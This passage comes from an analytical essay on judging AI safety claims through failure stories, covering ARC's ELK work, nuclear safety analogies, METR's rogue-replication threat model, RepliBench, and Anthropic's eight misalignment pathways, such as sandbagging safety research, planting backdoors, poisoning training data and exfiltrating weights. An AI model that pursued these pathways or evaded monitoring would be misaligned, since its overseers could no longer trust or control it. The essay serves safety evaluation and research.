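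Christiano said he would start from something like that, then ask what about the rule and the circumstance led the AI to kill people. He treats a story as "plausible until proven implausible". Nobody can specify a billion parameters one by one, so he adds detail a limited number of times and accepts the story if it is still coherent. Shah replied that he still didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's judgement.

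This is a serious limitation if the aim is to hold someone else to account. Two experts can read the same failure story and disagree about whether it refutes anything, whereas anyone who checks the coin example has to agree. A company can always say that a story about its product is implausible. The method works better for researchers testing their own ideas, who lose nothing by setting a low bar for plausibility.

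Other readers objected that the imagined models are unrealistic, because no real neural network would simulate atoms or deduce everything from a list of axioms. Christiano agreed, but expected powerful networks to do something like logical deduction and physical modelling as part of messier reasoning. He had seen no alignment method that works because a model is complicated, so he doubted that a method that failed on simple reasoning would succeed on complex reasoning. But he ruled out stories in which the model is too weak to matter.

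The standard may also be impossible to meet. Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm that seems to meet it at 25–50%, based largely on what he called "a soup of optimistic intuitions". He argued that researchers in theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn clearly why they can't. But those problems are usually stated exactly, and he admitted that his statement of this one was "incredibly imprecise". He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter.

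Another criticism, from a commenter on Demski's post, is that a researcher who rejects every idea with a possible flaw may discard a simple one that would have worked and end up with strange, complicated schemes. For example, an AI rewarded for approaching a diamond might learn to care about diamonds or about the reward process, and the commenter thought experiments could show which. Demski replied that someone defending an algorithm is free to answer a failure story with such evidence. That seems right, but it means we often can't tell from argument alone whether the story refutes the safety claim.

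### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded, applied the method to a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. People want a true answer when they ask the AI whether the diamond is still there, even if a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

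ARC presented its work as a game between a Builder, who proposes a way of training the AI to answer questions, and a Breaker, who describes a case in which it would fail. In one recurring counterexample, the Builder rewards answers that people judge correct, hoping that the AI will learn to report what it knows, but the AI could instead learn to predict what a person watching the video would believe. Both strategies earn the same reward whenever people know the right answer, so the training doesn't favor the truthful one, even though only that one is useful when the video misleads everyone.

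Demski thinks a well-played game should gradually become more formal. If the Breaker can find only a narrow technical objection, the broad idea has probably survived the broad objections, and the Builder needs to state it more exactly. One branch of ARC's work reached this stage. In a paper listed on ARC's website, researchers studied a formal definition of backdoors, partly because a model with a hidden trigger resembles a misaligned one, a similarity Ngo also noticed. The definition is a game between an attacker and a defender, so a worry about misaligned AI became something like an attacker specification.

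By May 2025, ARC was looking for explanations of a network's behaviour that a computer could use. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025), Hilton recommended three critical posts on the difficulties by David Matolcsi, a former colleague. ARC then chose a more concrete target, set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025). It aimed to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, and to do so better than by trying random inputs, which are likely to miss very rare failures.

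ARC's alternative is to work from the model's internals, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), one researcher's personal account, illustrates this by estimating how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If 520 of 1,000 numbers checked at random do, sampling gives an estimate of 52%. ARC's approach starts by presuming that half of all the numbers do and corrects only for those checked, which gives 50.000002%. The presumption could be badly wrong, but ARC thinks there would then be a reason, which someone could find and add to the calculation.

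ARC conjectures that some method of this kind can at least match random sampling on average, whatever the design of the network. In May 2026 it reported an early step towards this in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. For wide networks of a simple type, it can estimate the average output more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. But those networks are untrained, with random weights. For trained networks, ARC would need to identify the structure that training has added, and according to the June account, it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

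The old method still appears in this work. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a model's weights could be scrambled like that, studying the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC changed its algorithm in response and now plans to watch the network throughout training and record each new structure as it appears.

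The part of the plan closest to ELK is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag cases where a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. Work on it is mostly on hold. More than four years after ARC described the diamond in the vault, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the word "mechanistic" still has no clear definition.

Christiano returned to run ARC in August 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported his appointment to OpenAI's board the following month. In *Returning to ARC* (2026) he describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of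 reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks it uses as tests, but he now calls the bet "specific and falsifiable" and thinks that if it is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

Others have moved away from trying to understand networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's team has made a similar change, partly because it needs to investigate misbehaviour by current models.

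A reader of Christiano's announcement asked how ARC's methods would reveal that a chess-playing model had decided not to play well. Christiano answered that its estimated chance of winning would be lower in those games. For a takeover attempt, he suggested estimating the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated, which should jump when the attempt begins. He added that this wouldn't work if the AI took over in a way that investigators wouldn't notice, which is the same problem as with the hacked cameras. He thinks that asking what a much more thorough investigation would find could solve most of this problem.

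## Using failure stories to support a safety claim

Blocking ten failure stories may not support a safety claim much better than blocking one. A list of blocked stories is good evidence if it includes nearly everything that matters, or if every important story depends on one step that can't happen. Nuclear regulators have reasoned in both ways for decades. They also use both failure stories and attacker specifications, under separate names.

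### A specified accident and a specified attacker

A design basis accident is an event that a nuclear plant must withstand without endangering the public. In the classic example, the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor breaks suddenly and completely. Under American rules, designers must also assume that the plant loses its outside power supply and that one important safety component fails. The emergency cooling must still keep the metal around the fuel below 1,204°C.

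This failure story includes numbers. Engineers chose a sudden pipe break, which hardly anyone expects, because a plant that can cope with such a rapid loss of water ought to cope with smaller leaks too. This lets them use one story to represent many.

A design basis threat is a specification of the attacker. The public version in the American regulations describes well-trained people with military skills who are willing to die. They can split into groups, use several entrances and get help from an insider. The number of attackers is secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages a mock attack at each plant at least once every three years to see whether the guards can stop one. When it revised the specification in 2007, it left out a deliberate airliner crash, which it regarded as mainly other agencies' responsibility. The NRC said openly that a plant could therefore meet the standard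 without being able to survive such a crash.

The assumption that planning for a big leak also covers small ones failed at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve stuck open and the reactor slowly lost water. Because of misleading instruments, the operators thought it had too much, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The equipment could have handled the leak if the operators had left it running. A government study had warned in 1975 that small leaks and human error probably contributed more to the overall risk than a large pipe break did.

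### Fukushima

The engineers who designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on the waves that a 1960 earthquake in Chile had sent to that coast. The owner, TEPCO, raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 was about 14 to 15 metres high. The first four reactors stood on ground only 10 metres above the sea, so the water flooded backup generators and electrical equipment, much of it in basements, and three reactors melted down.

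A claim that the plant could survive a 6.1-metre wave may well have been true, but it did not cover higher waves. The security claims that failed because an attacker did something outside the specification had the same problem.

However, TEPCO had identified the right story in 2008, when it calculated that a large earthquake off that coast could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. The company doubted the assumptions and asked for more study. Christiano treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, but TEPCO in effect treated this one as implausible until someone could show that it was plausible.

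The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres. Its designers had expected a wave of about 3 metres but had built on ground 14.8 metres high. The reactors shut down safely because this margin was much larger than the official failure story required.

### The step that every story needs

In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare to keep their reactors cool during any outside event that knocks out both the normal power supply and the backup generators. A flood, an ice storm or something nobody has imagined could lead to a meltdown by cutting power for a long time. A plant that can get through the power loss is protected against all of them, as long as they do no other damage.

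People make a similar argument about AI, usually based on something that a model can't do:

> Every story on the list needs ability X.
> Tests show that this model lacks X.
> So this model can't cause the failure in any story on the list.

One set of tests can then address a long list of failure stories, as well as any unwritten ones that need the same ability. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument in *Safety Cases*. They describe three other ways to argue that an AI system is safe: that safeguards would contain it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that a credible AI adviser vouches for it.

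*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), for example, describes how AI agents could multiply outside human control. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes wrote it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. In their account, the agents escape their developer's control, earn money, use it to obtain computers, run more copies of themselves, and spread out so that the authorities can't shut them all down. The researchers found no decisive barrier that would stop capable agents from building a large population, although METR was giving more attention to other threat models.

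If nothing in the outside world would reliably stop the agents, a safety claim has to rest on what they can't do. But not every step in the story requires an ability from the model:

| Step | Could someone else do it for the model? |
|---|---|
| Get out of the developer's control | Yes. A thief could steal the weights, or the developer could publish them |
| Obtain money and computers | Partly. Human supporters could provide some |
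| Keep running while people try to shut it down | With difficulty, since helpers would have to stay hidden too |

Showing that a model can't copy its own weights would therefore rule out only some of the failure stories. Showing that it can't keep running under pressure would rule out more.

The UK's AI Security Institute built *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) to test for abilities of this kind. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover how well a model can obtain resources, get hold of model weights, set up copies on new computers and keep them running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten tries in 15 of the groups, or in 9 when only the hardest tasks in each group were counted. The researchers concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating by itself, because the models still struggled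 with some steps, such as passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies.

Those scores need careful reading, because a model that succeeds only once in 15 attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It would rarely complete a long chain of such steps without failing, but it might eventually finish if its failures had no consequences.

The conclusion also dates from April 2025 and describes models that are now old. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that success on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, though it still thought models were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in realistic conditions. In 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. This makes it much harder to claim that models can't operate on outside computers, although it isn't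 replication. A developer who wants to use an inability argument now has to base it on a harder step, and Anthropic has moved towards arguing that its models probably couldn't do much harm without anyone noticing.

The argument can fail in two places, and the possible errors add up:

> chance of harm ≤ chance that the model has X + chance that some story works without X

Suppose a company is 95% sure that its model lacks X and 98% sure that every route to harm needs X. The probability of harm is then at most 5% + 2% = 7%. Better testing reduces the 5%, unless the model deliberately does badly on the tests. The 2% depends on the list of failure stories, so the argument still partly relies on that list being complete.

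### Safety cases

Engineers in several industries put arguments like these into a safety case, which breaks the overall claim into narrower ones until each rests on a test, a calculation or a record. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to argue that an AI model can't seriously help with cyberattacks. The argument starts with accounts of how the harm could happen, followed by tasks that stand in for the difficult parts and then the model's results on those tasks.

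A safety case can fail even when it lists the right hazard. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case listed the hazard of fuel catching fire near a hot air duct, but nobody had assessed it properly. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave thought the root cause was a general belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and he recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

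### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed public attempts to support a safety claim with a list of failure stories. It covers the models the company had on 15 July. The strongest was Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were already using heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026).

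The section on misalignment concerns a model that misuses its access inside an organization, tampering with systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. (Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February had called this threat model "sabotage".) Anthropic lists eight pathways:

1. The model does deliberately poor work across safety research.
2. It sabotages particular pieces of safety research.
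3. It plants backdoors in code to help later misaligned models.
4. It corrupts the data that will train later models.
5. It copies its weights out of the company and operates by itself.
6. It keeps an unauthorized copy running inside the company.
7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

Each pathway is a whole family of stories in a single line. Anthropic then divides the expected harm from misalignment into three parts:

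> total = harm through the eight pathways + harm through unlisted pathways + harm from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose

To deal with the listed pathways, Anthropic asks what kind of misalignment might be behind them:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's argument |
|---|---|
| Kinds it already knows about | They exist, but they do little harm, and safeguards would probably limit it |
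| Severe, unknown and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist; safeguards are only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Severe, unknown and present only in certain situations | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably limit it |

Much of this depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to defeat the checks people use to watch and test them. A clean record is evidence of good behaviour, but very weak evidence if the models have that ability.

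For most kinds of harm, Anthropic's argument about safeguards also depends on a chain of four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some would happen where monitors could see them, the monitors would notice at least one, and people would then stop the harm. Anthropic doesn't calculate a combined probability for these steps. If each had a 90% chance of happening given the earlier ones, all four would happen about 66% of the time.

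Anthropic also disclosed some facts that weaken particular links, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses two of them. In one instance, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. Both facts matter because Anthropic relies on reading what its models write to catch bad intentions.

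Anthropic deals with unlisted pathways in its seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient". It supports this claim mostly by saying that staff looked for other important pathways and these eight were the best they could come up with. That is some evidence for the claim, because people who know the company's systems well are likely to think of the obvious dangers. But TEPCO's engineers also knew their plant well, and that didn't prevent the Fukushima accident.

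### METR's reviews

Anthropic called the risk from misalignment "very low" in February and raised its assessment to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE reported that it did so because of recent incidents in which models had broken into outside systems.

METR reviewed the August section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public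 evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. It suggested changes, and Jurkovic and colleagues made some small ones without altering their conclusions.

In effect, the reviewers replaced most of Anthropic's argument with an inability argument. This supports a safety claim less than it may seem to, because it has to be made again for every more capable model. Safeguards that worked against a capable model would give longer-lasting support, but the reviewers found that part of Anthropic's argument unconvincing.

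In an earlier case, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February risk report about AI that automates research and development. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model. The reviewers thought the sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse, and they found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". They also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously before it automated the work completely. If they had relied on the report alone, they would probably have disagreed with its conclusion. They agreed because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that it had automated a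 key field.

Anthropic updated that section in its August report and gave METR much more access to private data to check it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But the reviewers thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which it defines as AI doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic had said the models hadn't crossed it, though with less confidence than before.

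A correct conclusion can rest on a poor argument, and someone who checks only the conclusion won't notice. This matters most when the conclusion stops being correct, because a company that reuses the argument for its next model will still conclude that the model is safe.

Cotra, who now works on investigations of this kind at METR, thinks much of the talk about verifying safety claims is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims adequately cover all the important questions. She wants outside investigators to spend less time checking a company's argument and more time forming their own hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that readers can judge both the company and the investigators.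 She accepts that trade secrets will limit what investigators can publish. For example, METR published its methods for investigating an OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but not the prompts it used.

### Adding pathways and multiplying steps

None of Anthropic's eight pathways comes with an exact probability. Suppose a company did have good evidence that each had at most a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe. The chance that at least one did would then be at most 8%:

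> 1% + 1% + 1% + 1% + 1% + 1% + 1% + 1% = 8%

This holds regardless of how the pathways are related. The figure would be 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%, if they were independent, and 1% if they always happened together.

The 8% sum covers only the eight listed pathways. If the combined chance of the unlisted ones is at most u, the total is at most 8% + u, and the evidence about the eight doesn't show how big u is. A company could cut each listed figure to 0.1%, lowering their sum to 0.8%, without changing u.

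The 1% limit for each pathway also has to allow for mistakes in any claim that the pathways rely on. If the company is 90% sure that its models can't defeat its monitoring, each pathway can stay within 1% only if its chance of catastrophe is at most 10% when that claim is wrong, because 10% of 10% is already 1%. The company could easily work out all eight figures on the assumption that the monitoring works and forget to include the chance that it doesn't.

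The steps within a story multiply instead. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole story is:

> 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

The story probably won't happen, even though every step looks likely, so a developer can take some comfort about long plots. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance about pathways in which a model would have to act reliably for a long time without detection. It found less reassurance about harm from one-off actions, which have few steps that could fail.

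But the calculation covers only one specific story. If there were ten independent and equally likely stories, the chance that at least one would happen would be about 68%. Real stories share many of their steps, so the true figure would usually be lower, but it could still be well above 11%.

### How detail affects judgement

People are bad at this arithmetic when they don't do it on paper. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because every case of it is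 also a case of the first. But the first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%.

The same thing happened when people estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimate was 2.2% when no cause was given and 3.1% when the flood was caused by an earthquake in California. The added cause makes the event easier to imagine but less likely.

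In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes a related effect among experts on politics. After specialists on Canada and Japan worked through detailed scenarios for those countries' futures, they tended to give too much probability to dramatic changes, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Experts who drew on many different ideas were usually better forecasters than those who held to one big theory, but they were more affected by the scenarios. They were good at imagining how each one might come about.

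These findings are a reason to distrust a detailed failure story that feels likely, but they don't show that the 
general danger it illustrates is improbable. A reader who was convinced by the detail in the story of Alex could still be right about that danger, since there may be other reasons to expect it.

Detail can also make a list feel complete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (1978) by asking people to estimate what share of a car's failures to start came from each branch of a diagram, including one for "all other problems". One group saw the full diagram, and another saw a version without several of the main branches. Judging by the first group's answers, the second group should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but they assigned 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same sort of mistake. Someone who reads eight carefully described pathways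 may likewise underestimate the chance of one that isn't listed.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. Someone who breaks an event into enough stages and gives each a modest-sounding probability can make almost anything look unlikely, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each stage, Trump's overall chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination the next year.

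People often estimate the chance of a later step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown that the original doubts were exaggerated, so the fifth should look easier than it did at the start. In the ten-step story, suppose the first five steps each have an 80% chance, but anyone who had seen those five happen would give each remaining step 95%. The whole story then has a 25% chance, instead of the 11% that comes from giving every step 80%. People also tend to treat every listed stage as necessary when the event could happen without some of them, which is why Carlsmith added a little to the 5% from his six premises.

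Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a failure story can underestimate the risk, and judging a vivid story as a whole can overestimate it. A developer arguing for safety has a reason to split the story into many steps, and a critic has a reason to tell it vividly, so it is worth asking each to use both methods.

### Estimating the steps

Engineers have replaced some of this guesswork with models of how the steps in a failure combine. Nuclear safety analysts start with an event such as a broken pipe, trace what happens if each safety system works or fails, and use equipment records to estimate how likely each path is. AI developers have few comparable records, but researchers have begun to build similar models for AI misuse.

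In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks. For each, they estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it does. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, estimated how a given score on a hacking test would change these figures. The researchers then ran each cyberattack model many times, with values drawn from the range of estimates, to get a spread of possible results.

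The hospital gang illustrates why this can be useful. With invented figures, the expected damage per year might be:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 30 |
| Attacks per gang | 3 | 4 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected damage | $30 million | $90 million |

The damage triples, even though no single figure rises by more than half. A company that looked only at the chance of success would miss most of the increase.

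The weakest step is usually the inference from test scores to real attacks. An expert told that an AI model solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles still has to guess how often a real gang would succeed with its help. The simulated experts can produce many such guesses, but they don't add any real attacks to check them against. The nine models also leave out attacks that don't resemble any of them.

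Forecasters can estimate the total risk directly, without listing pathways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several leading AI models forecast the chance of catastrophic events. It also mentions experts' estimates of 0.3% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Such a forecast includes, at least in principle, pathways that nobody has written down. But it doesn't show a developer what to fix, and forecasters can't learn much from experience about an event that has never happened. It works better as a check on the list of pathways. If the listed pathways add up to 0.1% and good forecasters estimate 2%, either the forecasters are too pessimistic or the list is missing something.

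### Testing coverage

Nobody can prove that a list of failure stories about the world is complete. In its guidance for analysts, the NRC calls doubt about what may be missing "completeness uncertainty" and treats it separately from doubt about the numbers in a model. People can still collect evidence about how good a list is.

One way is to have two teams make lists without consulting each other. Suppose one finds 8 pathways and the other finds 10, with 5 in common. Half of the second team's pathways were on the first team's list, which suggests that the first team finds about half of what there is. That gives an estimate of 16 in total:

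> 8 × 10 ÷ 5 = 16

Together the teams have found 13 pathways, so about 3 are missing. Biologists count fish in a lake this way, and software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many faults their reviewers missed. The estimate is likely to be too low when some pathways are hard for everyone to think of. If all the researchers have read the same papers, their lists may agree closely and still omit the same danger.

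Different companies' lists might be less alike, and an outsider can compare them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment focused on rogue deployments, which are close to Anthropic's sixth pathway. Checking one story against four companies can show which of them haven't blocked it, but investigators can find a new story only if they are free to look beyond the one they started with.

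Researchers can also plant a problem and see whether the usual checks find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams who didn't know the aim to investigate. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could use the model but couldn't see its weights or training data, did not. This kind of exercise tests the investigators more than the list of failure stories, and a flaw that training produces by accident may be harder to find than a planted one. Still, if a method misses planted flaws, its failure to find accidental ones is weak evidence that there are none.

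The most convincing test is to compare an old list with what happened later. Since 1979 the NRC has reviewed events at American plants for "precursors", minor failures that could have become serious accidents if something else had gone wrong. Analysts can then check whether their models included the sequence. AI developers could do the same with every incident, as long as they write the list beforehand and decide what counts as a match. The second condition matters because Anthropic's four break-ins, for example, count as predicted if a general warning about recklessness is enough, but not if the list had to include an attack on a real company during a test.
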